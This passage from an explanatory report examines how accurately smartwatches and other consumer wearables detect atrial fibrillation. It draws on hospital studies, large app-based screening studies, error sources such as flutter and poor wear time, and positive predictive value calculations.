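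Cardiologists can also classify most of these recordings. In the Amsterdam study, the app could not classify 36 of 129 recordings. Its sensitivity was 66.2% with those counted as errors, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Wearable ECG Devices for Atrial Fibrillation and ST-Segment Changes*. Two physicians classified all but two of the 129 recordings, but they agreed only moderately on the 36 the app could not classify. *Clinical relevance of the single-lead ECG of the Apple Watch*, a conference abstract on the same study, gives a sensitivity of 90.6% for the physicians' readings of all the recordings. That is well below the 96% in the meta-analysis, so a doctor's reading is not always a reliable substitute for a 12-lead ECG.

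Inconclusive results may be most common among the people who most need a clear answer. In the ScanWatch study, the odds of an inconclusive result were about four times as high in people over 65 as in younger people, and nearly four times as high in people who already had an AF diagnosis as in people without one.

Home recordings may be inconclusive more often than hospital recordings. The American College of Cardiology's *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow Up Post AFib Ablation* (2026) describes a trial in patients who had undergone ablation, a procedure that destroys small areas of heart tissue to prevent AF. When the watch reported AF, it was right 96% of the time. But it did not classify a third of the recordings as either AF or normal rhythm, because of a high or low heart rate, a poor signal or an inconclusive result.

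### Episode length and time on the wrist

Studies in daily life can test the background features, which need no action from the wearer. *Real-World Accuracy of Wearable Activity Trackers for Detecting Medical Conditions* (Singh, 2024) pooled four studies of AF detection outside hospitals and laboratories. The results look similar to those from hospitals, with a sensitivity of 94.2%, a specificity of 95.3% and a PPV of 87.4%. With so few studies, a single one can change these figures noticeably, and removing the worst study raised the PPV to 93.6%.

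Implanted monitors provide a harder test because they also record AF that a watch had no opportunity to detect. In the six-month study of Apple's notification feature, the watch detected 21 of the 35 episodes of at least an hour that occurred during wear. Healio's *Data suggest Apple Watch appropriate for AF screening, but not disease management* reports that the feature detected 58% of episodes lasting one to 12 hours and 75% of longer ones. Those percentages correspond to 18 of 31 and 3 of 4, so the study had too few episodes over 12 hours to show a difference.

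In theory, the watch should detect nearly every episode longer than five hours, but it missed at least one that lasted more than 12 hours. Movement may have spoiled the readings, or the person may have worn the watch for only part of the episode. The researchers estimated wearing time from the watch's record of daily activity, and their estimate could easily be wrong by an hour or two.

Time off the wrist cost even more detections, because half of the 70 recorded episodes occurred then. The share of all episodes detected is the share that occurred during wear multiplied by the share of those that the software detected:

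35/70 × 21/35 = 50% × 60% = 30%.

Perfect software would have raised this figure to 50%, and constant wear would have raised it to 60% if detection had stayed the same. The researchers asked participants to wear the watch for at least 14 waking hours a day, or 58% of the day. Most participants presumably charged it at night, when they were lying still and the optical sensor would have worked best.

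Everyone in the study already had an AF diagnosis, so it probably does not give a fair estimate for the people Apple's feature is meant for. The analysis included at most ten episodes per person, to keep a few people with very frequent AF from dominating the result. The 70 episodes therefore may not include all the AF that occurred.

Fitbit's alert rule should catch shorter episodes than Apple's. It requires at least 30 minutes of irregular rhythm, according to *Artificial intelligence-enabled atrial fibrillation detection using smartwatches*, whereas Apple's requires at least an hour. A 45-minute episode during sleep could therefore trigger an alert on a Fitbit but not, by itself, on an Apple Watch.

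*Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration* (Uhe, 2026) discusses Find-AF 2 Watch, a German pilot study that examined the effect of episode length. The study, whose results came out in October 2026, enrolled 155 patients with a recent ischaemic stroke and an implanted monitor. It randomly assigned 60 of them to wear either an Apple Watch Series 10 or a PulseOn device. Both devices used PPG and vibrated when they detected an irregular pulse.

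Detection depended largely on how long episodes lasted and how long patients wore the device. Patients who charged their devices less often also wore them longer, and their devices detected more AF. This fits the six-month study and suggests that better batteries could improve detection without software changes.

The researchers found no significant difference between the two devices, but the pilot had at most 60 patients, and fewer with AF, so it could have missed a large difference. The published account gives no detection rates for episodes of different lengths, although these were the main outcome. It reports a median follow-up of four years, which cannot be time spent wearing a Series 10, because Apple released that watch in September 2024. The figure may refer to Find-AF 2, the larger trial the patients came from.

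Briosa e Gala's 2025 doctoral thesis reports similar problems with two devices. In a study at three British centres, automatic detection missed about one in three episodes of AF on the Apple Watch and one in eight on the CART Ring, a sensor worn on the finger. Another study in the thesis linked an implanted monitor to software that texted patients after more than 30 minutes of AF. Patients acknowledged 99.6% of the messages, typically within five minutes. With the watch and the ring, detection was poor, patients acknowledged fewer alerts, and many did not wear the devices as much as they should have. Inadequate wear is not a problem with an implanted monitor because patients cannot take it off.

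### Measuring the total time in AF

For people already diagnosed with AF, the AF burden may be more useful than a single alert because it could show, for example, whether a treatment has reduced the time they spend in AF. *Wearable Devices for Quantifying Atrial Fibrillation Burden* (2025) pooled six studies that compared wearables with a reference ECG in 448 patients, with an average of about three and a half days of usable recordings per patient. The mean error was 1%, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) from −4% to 7%. The smartwatch studies alone gave similar results.

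Individual estimates can be inaccurate even when the average error is close to zero, as the wide limits of agreement for Apple's AFib History feature showed. Errors can also cancel out within a single recording. If someone spends 20 of 100 hours in AF, and the software misses two of those hours but wrongly flags two others, it correctly estimates the burden at 20% despite missing a tenth of the AF.

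Continuous ECG recording can reduce these errors. *A Deep Neural Network for Interpreting Wearable Electrocardiogram Data in Atrial Fibrillation* (Rantula, Lipponen and colleagues, 2026) tested a consumer chest strap that records a single-lead ECG. The 116 participants had come to a Finnish emergency department with AF or atrial flutter that had begun less than 48 hours earlier. They wore the strap and a three-lead reference recorder for about four hours, and most returned to a normal rhythm during that time. A neural network classified each ten-second segment of the recording as AF or flutter, as another rhythm, or as unreadable.

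The network detected 191.5 of 199 hours of AF, or 96.2%, with unreadable stretches counted as missed. In 219 hours of readable recordings without AF or flutter, it wrongly reported AF for about four minutes in total. It usually detected the return to normal rhythm within a minute. Its estimates of AF burden agreed closely with the reference, with an intraclass correlation of 0.96, where 1 would be perfect. This correlation tends to be high when patients differ greatly, as they did here, so it might be lower among people who all have little AF.

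These results come from a chest strap worn under supervision, and a watch's signal would be noisier. They also exclude 11 of the 127 recruits, whose recordings were missing or corrupt. But they are relevant to the argument about unfamiliar cases, because a network that looked for only two related rhythms could handle a clear change in its input. The developers had trained the network on 15,816 ECG recordings, none of them single-lead. To use it with the strap, they copied the single signal into all three of the network's inputs without retraining it.

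The network did much worse on atrial flutter, which can produce an almost regular pulse. It detected 55.8% of the 24 hours of flutter recorded, which came from only 17 participants. The option to mark data as unreadable barely helped, because the network used it for only 0.4 hours of flutter and classified another 10.2 hours as a rhythm other than AF or flutter.

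## Heart conditions, bodies and circumstances that change the accuracy

Atrial flutter is one of several conditions that can cause errors in AF software. Many accuracy studies exclude these conditions by recruiting only people in AF or normal rhythm. Two large hospital studies included patients with a wide range of heart problems, so they test how a device that looks for one condition handles others. In both, Apple's ECG app left about a fifth of recordings unclassified. When it did give an answer, it was wrong more often than in Apple's own study.

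### Two studies of patients with varied hearts

*Are smartwatch health apps to detect atrial fibrillation smart enough?* (2022), an Elsevier press release, describes a study of 734 consecutive hospital patients by Racine, Strik and colleagues at Bordeaux University Hospital. Each patient had a 12-lead ECG, immediately followed by a 30-second Apple Watch ECG. The app recognised AF in 78% of the patients who were in AF and correctly reported no AF in 81% of those who were not. A heart-rhythm specialist who read the same watch recordings without knowing the diagnosis recognised AF in 97% of the patients who were in AF and correctly ruled it out in 89% of those who were not.

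The news site MDedge reports that, of the 539 patients in normal rhythm, the app classified 437 correctly, labelled 7 as AF and left 95 unclassified. The specificity of 81% is low almost entirely because of the unclassified recordings. Among the recordings that the app classified, specificity was 98%.

MDedge also gives a sensitivity of 69%, and *Detection of Arrhythmias Using Smartwatches* (Bogár, Pető and colleagues, 2024) reports a 95% confidence interval of 61% to 76% for this figure. It is based on 187 patients "in AF", but only 154 had AF. The other 33 were apparently patients with atrial flutter or atrial tachycardia (a fast rhythm that starts from one spot in the atria), because 33 patients had one of these rhythms. If so, the app recognised 120 of the 154 patients with AF and labelled only 9 of the other 33 as AF.

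*Diagnostic performance of single-lead electrocardiograms from the Apple watch and CART ring* (Briosa e Gala, Sharp and colleagues, 2025) tested the Apple Watch and the CART Ring on 483 patients with cardiovascular disease at three British hospitals. The CART Ring records a single-lead ECG when the wearer touches it with a finger of the other hand. Patients used both devices in random order, each at the same time as a 12-lead ECG, and could try again if interference spoiled the first recording. The 12-lead ECG showed AF in 194 patients and flutter or atrial tachycardia in 48.

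With unclassified recordings counted as errors, the ring had a sensitivity of 84.6% and the watch 69.1%. The ring left 1.9% of all recordings unclassified and the watch 20.1%. The published percentages imply roughly these results for patients in AF:

| Device's result | Apple Watch | CART Ring |
|---|---|---|
| AF | 69% | 85% |
| No AF | 12% | 13% |
| Unclassified | 19% | 2% |

The ring detected more AF because it answered more often. It wrongly reported no AF about as often as the watch did.

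Across all 483 patients, the ring classified 88 more recordings than the watch, with about 80 more correct answers and 8 more wrong ones. If a wrong answer is ten times as harmful as an inconclusive one, the 8 extra errors did as much harm as 80 inconclusive results, so having 88 fewer inconclusive results only just made up for them.

### What the doctors' readings show

Cardiologists who read the single-lead recordings recognised AF with a sensitivity of 95.4% for the watch and 94.3% for the ring. The recordings therefore usually contain enough information to identify AF, but the software does not use all of it. Doctors also identified the correct rhythm in 74 of the 97 watch recordings that the software left unclassified. About half of those 97 were of high quality.

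Briosa e Gala and colleagues suggest that the ring's low rate of unclassified recordings reflects both better software and a better signal, but their results support only the software explanation. About 78% of the watch's recordings and 79% of the ring's were of high quality, and doctors found 17 ring recordings uninterpretable, compared with 7 from the watch. The accuracy of the watch's software also fell more when recording quality was lower, from 76.6% on high-quality recordings to 51.7% on intermediate ones, while the ring's fell from 90.2% to 87.7%.

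The study used version 1 of Apple's ECG software, which has a limit of 120 beats a minute. Only 8 of the 97 unclassified recordings were above that limit, so version 2's higher limit alone would have made little difference.

Doctors did less well at ruling out AF. Their specificity on the watch recordings was 89.6%, so they saw AF in about 30 patients who did not have it, 24 of whom had flutter or atrial tachycardia. Briosa e Gala and colleagues blame the heavy filtering of single-lead recordings, which can hide the small waves from the atria. Better software might not be able to distinguish flutter and atrial tachycardia from AF without a better signal.

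### Why extra beats look like AF

An extra beat arrives early, and a longer gap usually follows it. A made-up pulse of 75 beats a minute with one extra beat might have intervals of 0.80, 0.50, 1.10, 0.80 and 0.80 seconds. The root mean square of successive differences is 0.37 seconds, higher than the 0.31 seconds in the earlier AF example. Software that measured only the amount of irregularity would rate this pulse as more likely to be AF than the AF example. To tell the two apart, software also has to recognise that the irregularity here comes from one early beat in an otherwise steady rhythm.

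Apple tested version 2 of its ECG app on several rhythms that could cause such errors. The last column below gives the recordings that the app labelled as AF as a share of all recordings, including those it left unclassified.

| Condition | Left unclassified | Labelled AF |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent extra beats from the atria | 19.8% | 18.8% |
| Mixed rhythm | 46.5% | 15.9% |
| Frequent extra beats from the ventricles | 48.8% | 12.3% |
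| Bundle branch block (slow conduction in the ventricles) | Not given | 7.9% |
| Atrial tachycardia | Not given | 7.7% |
| First-degree atrioventricular block (delayed conduction to the ventricles) | 10.2% | 2.2% |

Extra beats from the atria may be harder to recognise than those from the ventricles, which have a wide, unusual shape. Atrial beats usually travel through the ventricles by the normal route, so their main electrical complex looks normal. First-degree block causes few errors because every impulse still gets through with a similar delay, so the beats stay evenly spaced.

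Apple's main study of version 2 also contained 69 recordings of rhythms other than AF and normal rhythm, or of heart rates outside the app's limits. The app labelled 37 of them as AF, 9 as normal rhythm and most of the rest as inconclusive or poor. Apple excluded these recordings when it calculated its specificity of 99.3%. Including them lowers specificity among classified recordings to 91.8%, almost the same as the 91.7% that Briosa e Gala and colleagues found for version 1.

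These 69 recordings made up less than 7% of those with a readable reference ECG, but they accounted for 37 of the 40 false AF results. This supports one prediction of the argument for a narrow scope, that false alarms come mostly from rhythms that resemble AF and seldom from normal rhythm. The British study supports it less strongly, because although 62.5% of the watch's false AF results came from flutter or atrial tachycardia, 31.3% came from normal rhythm.

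### Why atrial flutter escapes

In atrial flutter, an electrical impulse circles through an atrium at a steady rate, often about 300 times a minute. If the atrioventricular node lets through every fourth impulse, the pulse is a steady 75 beats a minute. The intervals between beats are all 0.8 seconds, so a test for irregularity detects less variation than in a healthy heart. If the node switches between letting through every second, third and fourth impulse, the intervals vary between 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 seconds, and the pulse can look like AF.

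Patel (2026) describes a patient who used a phone camera to measure the pulse in the face. The system missed flutter in which every third impulse got through.

Half of the 48 British patients with flutter or atrial tachycardia had an irregular pulse, and half had a regular one:

| Apple Watch result | Irregular pulse | Regular pulse |
|---|---|---|
| AF | 9 | 1 |
| Sinus rhythm | 10 | 12 |
| Unclassified | 5 | 11 |

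The results for flutter with a regular pulse are expected, since the software looks for irregularity. But the watch also detected fewer than half of the cases with an irregular pulse, perhaps because the intervals between beats in flutter tend to repeat a few values, unlike those in AF.

The watch labelled 22 of the 48 patients as being in sinus rhythm. A study of AF detection counts these results as correct, although the patients were not in sinus rhythm. The argument for a narrow scope depends on a "not AF" label, which is a weaker claim than "sinus rhythm". The ring's software does use "Not AF", which is accurate for flutter.

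Missing atrial flutter matters because flutter, like AF, can lead to stroke. Briosa e Gala and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of people with AF also have flutter.

Version 2 of the app could misclassify some flutter that version 1 left unclassified. Four of the eight British recordings above 120 beats a minute were flutter or atrial tachycardia, which version 1 did not classify because they were too fast. Under Apple's *ECG app Instructions for Use*, regular flutter at 140 beats a minute could receive a "high heart rate" result. That result would draw attention to the fast heart rate, but it could also suggest that the rhythm is otherwise normal.

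### Slow, wide and paced rhythms

Poor recordings caused 60% of the unclassified results in Bordeaux, slow heart rates 34% and fast ones 6%. A heart can beat slowly because the sinoatrial node fires too seldom or pauses (sinus node dysfunction), or because of a more serious form of atrioventricular block, in which some or all impulses fail to reach the ventricles.

The Bordeaux researchers counted every unclassified recording from a patient without AF as a false positive. With those recordings included, the risk of a false positive was 2.9 times as high in patients with extra beats as in patients without them, 3.7 times as high with sinus node dysfunction and 7.8 times as high with atrioventricular block. Only 7 of the 102 false positives among patients in normal rhythm were actual AF results, so the ratios mostly reflect unclassified recordings. This makes the press release misleading in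 its claim that patients with extra beats from the ventricles were three times as likely to get a false AF diagnosis.

An unclassified result with a note about a low heart rate may still help someone with serious heart block. In the British study, 3 of the 16 watch recordings below 50 beats a minute came from patients with complete heart block, in which no impulses from the atria reach the ventricles. But 9 of the 16 showed ordinary sinus rhythm.

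Special fibres normally carry each electrical impulse quickly through both ventricles. If some of them fail, the impulse spreads slowly through the muscle, and the complex on the ECG becomes wider. Among the Bordeaux patients counted as having AF, those with wide complexes were 2.6 times as likely to have it missed or left unclassified, and they accounted for 21 of the 58 such failures. Of all the patients in the study, 18% had wide complexes.

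Apple has not published enough about its classifier to establish why the software performs poorly on wide complexes. Strik attributes the app's errors to its reliance on variation in the intervals between beats, but wide complexes do not make those intervals more regular. The software may locate wide beats less precisely, or it may use their shape as well as their timing.

A pacemaker that stimulates the ventricles at a steady rate keeps the pulse regular even while the atria are in AF, which removes the irregularity that the software uses to detect AF. Stimulating the ventricles also widens the QRS complexes on the ECG. In the Bordeaux study, pacing raised the risk of missed or unclassified AF 2.5-fold, though only 39 of the 734 patients had a paced rhythm.

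Many studies exclude some or all patients with ventricular pacing. Briosa e Gala and colleagues excluded 15 such patients, and *Accuracy of the Apple watch for detection of AF* admitted people with implanted devices only if the devices paced the ventricles less than 5% of the time. Manufacturers' guidance on pacemakers differs. Withings' *Move ECG Important information regarding ECG recordings* tells people with pacemakers not to use the watch's ECG, while Apple's guide *What is an ECG* lists a pacemaker among the possible reasons for an inconclusive result.

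### Skin, cold and movement

Apple's test of 1,124 people with varied skin tones found no clinically relevant difference in accuracy, but its 1.3 million readings make the evidence look stronger than it is. Nearly 5% of the participants, at most about 56 people, had the darkest of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale. Apple does not report how many of them had AF, but even if all of them did, the margin of error for a sensitivity of 90% would be about eight percentage points. Apple also reports sensitivity and specificity without the share of readings that failed. If the watch discarded more readings from people with dark skin, it could miss more of their AF while remaining equally accurate on the readings it kept.

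Later studies do not settle the question. Apple's 2021 study of the notification feature had 57 Black participants, but the Innolitics summary does not give their results separately. The British study was independent of Apple but tested ECGs, which do not use light. Its patients were also 97% White, and it excluded people with tattoos on their wrists or fingers.

The notification feature's label warns that dark tattoos, movement and reduced blood flow, for instance from cold, can affect its readings. Apple tested several such conditions before the feature's release:

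| Condition | People | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| Riding in a car | 44 | 1,434 |
| Hand and finger movements | 20 | 246 |
| Low blood flow | 102 | 2,461 |
| Hand tremor | 143 | 936 |

The purpose was to find conditions that repeatedly cause the same false reading. The FDA's summary at Innolitics gives no error rates for any of the four and lists no test of tattoos.

Cold and tattoos weaken the optical signal, so they most likely lead to fewer usable readings and more missed AF. A tremor that lasts all day could also cause false alerts, because it may add the same false pattern to one reading after another.

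Poor conditions can cause false alarms in optical systems. In Patel's phone-camera test, dim or uneven light led to one false alarm. The system agreed with a portable ECG on 18 of 19 good-quality recordings and 3 of 4 poor ones. The test had one patient and few recordings, so it only illustrates the problem.

Apple found that the ECG app produced more unreadable recordings after exercise, when people were sweating, and in people whose hearts produce a weak signal between the arms. The watch records only the part of the heart's electrical signal that points along the line from one arm to the other. If a signal of strength *A* points at an angle *θ* to that line, the watch records *A* × cos *θ*, which is half the signal at 60 degrees and almost none at 90 degrees. Apple noticed this weak signal particularly in people with a low body mass index, whose hearts may sit more upright in the chest.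 The watch's dry metal contacts also pick up more noise than the gel electrodes used in hospitals.

Exercise did not reduce accuracy on the recordings that version 2 could classify. Sensitivity was 98.6% after five minutes on an exercise bike and 98.5% at rest. Participants recorded their ECGs after they stopped exercising, so this does not show how accurate the app is during movement. Withings tells users not to record an ECG during physical activity, or at temperatures below 0°C or above 35°C.

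### Excluded, unclassified or wrong

These failures have different consequences depending on whether the label excludes the person, the software gives no classification, or it gives a wrong one.

Labels exclude people mainly by diagnosis. The ECG app's label would rule out many of the patients with known flutter or frequent extra beats, but it cannot exclude people whose flutter has not been diagnosed. Someone who uses a watch to look for undiagnosed AF may equally have undiagnosed flutter. The label lists tattoos and cold only as limitations, so they do not exclude anyone.

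Wearers can tell when an ECG is unclassified and can try again or see a doctor, but they can't tell when the notification feature discards a reading. Someone with poor blood flow to the wrist may therefore believe that the watch is checking for AF when it seldom gets a usable reading.

The table compares how often the ECG software gave no classification or a wrong one. Flutter counts as AF in the Bordeaux figures and as "not AF" in the British ones, which appears to be how each study classified it.

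| Study | Correct | Unclassified | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's study of version 1, patients in AF or normal rhythm | 88% | 11% | 1% |
| Bordeaux, Apple Watch | 78% | 19% | 3% |
| Britain, Apple Watch | 71% | 20% | 9% |
| Britain, CART Ring | 88% | 2% | 11% |

A false "sinus rhythm" result is often the more dangerous error, because it gives the wearer no reason to check further. In the British study, about 24 of the 194 patients in AF received this result, as did the 22 with flutter or atrial tachycardia.

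On the recordings it classified, version 1 had a sensitivity of 98.3% in Apple's study but 84.8% in the British one. The software left more recordings unclassified in the British group, whose recordings were harder to classify, and still gave many more wrong answers. This is evidence against the argument for a narrow scope, which implies that accuracy on classified recordings should be similar in unusual and ordinary patients.

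Ordinary wearers are generally younger and healthier than these hospital patients, so fewer of them should have the conditions that cause such errors. The British results apply better to older people with heart disease, who are also among the people most likely to have AF.

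## Alerts in hundreds of thousands of users

Three studies, one each with Apple, Fitbit and Huawei devices, followed ordinary owners who signed up through an app. Together they included more than a million people, of whom 0.7% received an alert.

### The Apple Heart Study

Stanford University researchers ran the Apple Heart Study with funding from Apple. The study enrolled 419,297 people in eight months and was the first test of a watch's AF alerts on this scale. The 226 people whose results the FDA reviewed in 2018 were early participants. Over a median of 117 days, 2,161 participants (0.52%) received an alert. The share was 0.16% among people under 40 and 3.2% among those over 65, according to Healio (2019).

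Most people who received an alert dropped out before having an ECG to check it. The table uses figures from Healio's *Apple Heart Study publication offers further insights on AF detection from wearables* (2019).

| Stage | People | Share of those alerted |
|---|---|---|
| Received an alert | 2,161 | 100% |
| Had a first video visit | 945 | 44% |
| Received an ECG patch by post | 658 | 30% |
| Returned a patch that the researchers could analyse | 450 | 21% |

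The patch showed AF in 34% of the 450, or about 153 people. The industry news site MedTech Dive reports that the study missed its precision target for this figure because too few people returned their patches. A confidence interval also wouldn't cover the uncertainty from the other 1,711 alerted people, who had no patch results. If none of them had AF, the share among everyone alerted would be 7%, and if all of them did, it would be 86%. Neither extreme is likely, but people who complete a video visit and wear a patch for a week may differ from those who ignore an alert.

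### What the 34% and the 84% measure

The study's best-known results come from people who wore a recording patch for a week, starting about two weeks after an alert. During that week, 34% of them had AF. Of the 86 people who received another alert while wearing the patch, 72 (84%) were in AF at that moment. For single irregular tachograms, the PPV was 71%.

AF that comes and goes could account for the whole gap. If 84% of first alerts were correct and 40% of the people with real AF had it again during the patch week, the result would be 34%. But 84%, like the PPV in the FDA's file, is probably too high for first alerts, so the share that were correct probably lies between 34% and 84%.

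Later diagnoses also suggest 34% is too low. Of 249 participants whose patch showed no AF and who later answered a question about diagnosis, 76 (30.5%) said a doctor had since diagnosed AF. If the same were true of everyone with a clear patch, the share with AF would rise from 34% to 54%, but some of that AF may have started after the alert.

About 40% of the people whose patches showed no AF had another arrhythmia, mostly extra beats. This only weakly supports the prediction that false alarms come mainly from rhythms that resemble AF, because nobody gave patches to similar people without an alert, who may have had extra beats too.

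The study also cannot give the feature's sensitivity, because people without an alert did not receive patches. A survey at the end of the study gives a hint. MedTech Dive reports that 404 of 929 respondents with an alert had a new AF diagnosis, as did 3,070 of 293,015 without one. Nearly nine in ten of the new diagnoses were therefore in people who had received no alert.

The actual sensitivity could be higher or lower than 12%. Some respondents may have reported an old or mistaken diagnosis, or had AF only when the watch was off. But people without an alert had less reason to get an ECG, so the survey probably missed more of their AF.

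The patch recordings partly show how often the watch missed AF, but only in people who had already received one alert. About 153 people had AF while wearing the patch that week, and only 72 of them (47%) received an alert during an episode. Episodes shorter than an hour explain few of these misses, since Healio reports that 89% of the people with AF on the patch had an episode of at least an hour. Many of those episodes may still have been too short for a feature that checked the pulse every two hours, or may have occurred while the wearer was moving.

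### Fitbit's stricter rule

*Detection of Atrial Fibrillation in a Large Population Using Wearable Devices* (Lubitz, Faranesh and colleagues, 2022) tested Fitbit's feature on 455,699 people between May 2020 and January 2021. Fitbit funded the study, and researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital did the statistical analysis. The participants had a median age of 47, and 71% were women.

Fitbit's software analyses the pulse in five-minute tachograms and starts a new one every two and a half minutes while the wearer is still. An alert requires 11 irregular tachograms in a row, which together cover 30 minutes (5 + 10 × 2.5). Apple's rule, by contrast, allows a normal tachogram among the irregular ones.

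The feature alerted 4,728 people (1.0%) over a median of 122 days. The rate was 3.6% among those aged 65 or over and 0.7% among younger participants. About half of the alerts came from pulse data that the devices recorded before the person joined the study. Only 1,671 people completed a video visit, and 1,057 returned a patch with usable data. The patch showed AF in 340 of them (32.2%).

During the patch week, 241 people had another alert. Cardiologists could not read the matching ECG for 16 of them. Of the other 225, 221 were in atrial fibrillation at the time, which gives a positive predictive value of 98.2%. The researchers had aimed to show that it was above 70%.

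Lubitz and colleagues also calculated a sensitivity of 67.6% (230 of 340) for the patch week. This is higher than the 47% for Apple, partly because the alert and the AF did not have to coincide. It also applies only to people who had already had an alert, who probably had longer or more frequent AF than most undiagnosed patients. Their longest episode lasted a median of seven hours.

Movement was the main obstacle to detection. Participants wore their devices for a median of 23 hours a day, but the software could analyse only eight of those hours, mostly during sleep. Three-quarters of the repeat alerts came during sleep, but 22% of the people with AF had it only when awake.

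### Huawei's broader definition of a correct alert

*Mobile Health Technology for Atrial Fibrillation Screening Using Photoplethysmography-Based Smart Devices* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) covers 187,912 people in China who used Huawei watches or wristbands between October 2018 and May 2019. Their mean age was 35, and 87% were men. The devices took a one-minute reading every ten minutes. The software sent an alert if all of the first ten readings suggested AF, or if the share of suspicious readings later passed a threshold. The developers set that threshold to keep the PPV above 85%.

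The devices alerted 424 people, or 0.23% of users. Doctors followed up 262 of them and confirmed AF in 227, or 87%. If none of the other 162 had AF, the share among everyone alerted would be 54%.

The confirmation rate is surprisingly high compared with the 32% and 34% in the American studies. Huawei's doctors used a clinical evaluation, a standard ECG or a 24-hour recording, all of which should catch less AF than a week-long patch. One possible explanation is that many of these people had AF that lasted. The 227 had an average of 824 suspicious readings each, equivalent to almost six days of uninterrupted AF if every reading counted separately. Doctors could also consider medical history, and some patients had an earlier diagnosis.

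Guo and colleagues also give a per-signal PPV of 91.6% (confidence interval 91.5% to 91.8%). They divided the 186,956 suspicious readings from people with confirmed AF by the 203,985 from everyone followed up. This counts every suspicious reading from a person with AF as correct, even if the heart was in normal rhythm at the time. The figure therefore mainly shows that people with confirmed AF produced more suspicious readings than people without it.

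| | Apple | Fitbit | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 419,297 | 455,699 | 187,912 |
| People alerted | 0.52% | 1.0% | 0.23% |
| Share of those alerted whom doctors or patches checked | 21% | 22% | 62% |
| AF found at the check | 34% | 32% | 87% |
| What counts as a correct alert | AF on the patch during a later alert | AF on the patch during a later alert | A doctor's diagnosis of AF after the first alert |
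| PPV | 84% (72 of 86) | 98.2% (221 of 225) | 87% (227 of 262) |

The PPVs for Apple and Fitbit were measured in similar ways, and the difference between them is too large to be due to chance. Fitbit's requirement of 11 consecutive irregular readings is a plausible reason, though the participants also differed. Huawei's 87% measures something different, so it can't be used to rank Huawei's software against the other two.

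*Consumer-Led Screening for Atrial Fibrillation* (Guo, Zhang and Lip, 2022) reports a later extension of Huawei's study, covering 2,852,217 users up to December 2021. Of these, 12,244 (0.43%) received an alert. Doctors followed up 5,227 of them and confirmed AF in 4,903, which is 93.8% of those followed up but only 40% of everyone alerted. The alert rate rose with age, from 0.10% of users under 40 to 7.26% of those over 85.

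It also rose with the length of monitoring, from 0.10% in the first two weeks to 3.86% beyond three years. Only 1,011 people were in that last group, and people who keep using a heart-monitoring app for three years may have more reason to worry about their hearts. Even so, the Apple and Fitbit studies lasted only about four months, so they probably recorded a fraction of the alerts that a watch gives over its lifetime.

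### How prevalence changes the value of an alert

PPV can be calculated for any group of users from the test's sensitivity (*S*), its specificity (*C*) and the share of users with AF (*P*):

PPV = *S* × *P* / (*S* × *P* + (1 − *C*) × (1 − *P*))

The table assumes 100,000 users and the 88.6% sensitivity from Apple's study of version 2.0. It compares two specificities: the study's estimate of 99.3%, and 97.5%, which is near the lower end of that estimate's confidence interval.

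| Users with AF | Specificity | Correct alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.3% | 443 | 697 | 39% |
| 5% | 99.3% | 4,430 | 665 | 87% |
| 0.5% | 97.5% | 443 | 2,488 | 15% |
| 5% | 97.5% | 4,430 | 2,375 | 65% |

The number of correct alerts rises with the prevalence of AF, but the number of false alerts hardly changes because almost everyone is free of AF even in groups where it is more common. As a result, nearly nine in ten alerts from a watch can be correct in a group of older people, while fewer than half the alerts from the same watch may be correct in a group of young people.

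The large studies cannot measure sensitivity, but they set a minimum for specificity. Even if all 2,161 alerts in the Apple Heart Study had been false, 99.5% of the participants would have gone about four months without a false alert. The same calculation gives at least 99.0% for Fitbit and 99.8% for Huawei. A specificity of 97.5% is therefore much too low for users like these, at least with the software the studies tested.

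Even a specificity of 99.3% may be an underestimate for ordinary Apple Watch users. It would mean false alerts for 0.7% of them within two weeks, more than the 0.52% who had any alert in four months. Version 2.0 is different software, which may explain the gap, but the two false alerts in its study may also have been due to chance, or its participants may have had more irregular rhythms than most wearers. If the specificity were 99.7%, the PPV would be 60% at a prevalence of 0.5%.

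This is good evidence for one part of the argument for a narrow scope. Most wearers have a normal rhythm, and the software very rarely misclassifies it as AF.

Alerts were not more reliable in people aged 65 or over, although the higher prevalence of AF at that age should make them so. The PPV for this age group was 78% in Apple's study and 97.0% in Fitbit's, slightly below the overall figures. This is probably because these PPVs come from people who had already received an alert. AF is common in that group at any age, so age makes less difference to prevalence, while older people have more of the extra beats that can cause false alerts.

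### What people do after an alert

Many people contact a doctor after an alert. In the Apple Heart Study, 1,376 of the people alerted returned a survey after 90 days, and 76% of them had contacted the study's doctors or their own (Stanford Medicine, 2019). The people who did not return the survey may have been less likely to seek care. If none of them contacted a doctor, the share among everyone alerted would be 48%.

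Alerts also led to more tests and treatment. MedTech Dive reports that 787 participants saw a doctor outside the study. Of these, 28% received a new medication, 33% were referred to a specialist and 36% were advised to have more tests. These figures do not show how many of the people treated had AF, or whether the treatment helped them.

The patch found something urgent in 20 of the 450 people who returned one, or 4%. NEJM Clinician, a review service for doctors, reports that the researchers contacted these participants immediately. Eighteen had AF with a heart rate above 200 beats a minute, one had a pause of more than six seconds between beats, and one had a run of fast beats from the ventricles.

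In Fitbit's study, about a third of the alerted people who had a video visit and answered the final survey reported a new AF diagnosis. About a quarter of alerted respondents who skipped the visit also reported one, compared with 1% of respondents who got no alert. The most common reason people gave for skipping the visit was that they had talked to their own doctor instead.

Huawei's study provides more detail on treatment, because 216 of the 227 people with confirmed AF joined a care programme. Of the 54 patients at high risk of stroke, 43 were taking anticoagulants at the start of the programme and 42 were three months later, so the rate of about 80% that Guo and colleagues emphasise had already been reached at the start. Among the 71 patients at intermediate risk, the number taking anticoagulants rose from 9 to 29.

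MobiHealthNews' *Apple Watch's abnormal pulse feature driving many unnecessary healthcare visits* describes a Mayo Clinic study of 264 patients' records. The researchers warn of excessive use of health care and anxiety among the "worried well", but only 15.5% of the records explicitly mentioned an abnormal pulse alert. Doctors may not have recorded every alert, but the study is weak evidence that alerts, rather than the watch in general, caused the visits. It also cannot show how common unnecessary visits are among all wearers.

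### Anxiety and false reassurance

Estimates of how many people become anxious depend on whom researchers count. In Fitbit's study, 1,124 participants reported stress or anxiety from taking part, which is 0.25% of everyone enrolled. But 99% of enrolled participants never received an alert. If all the reports came from people who did, 24% of those who received an alert reported stress or anxiety.

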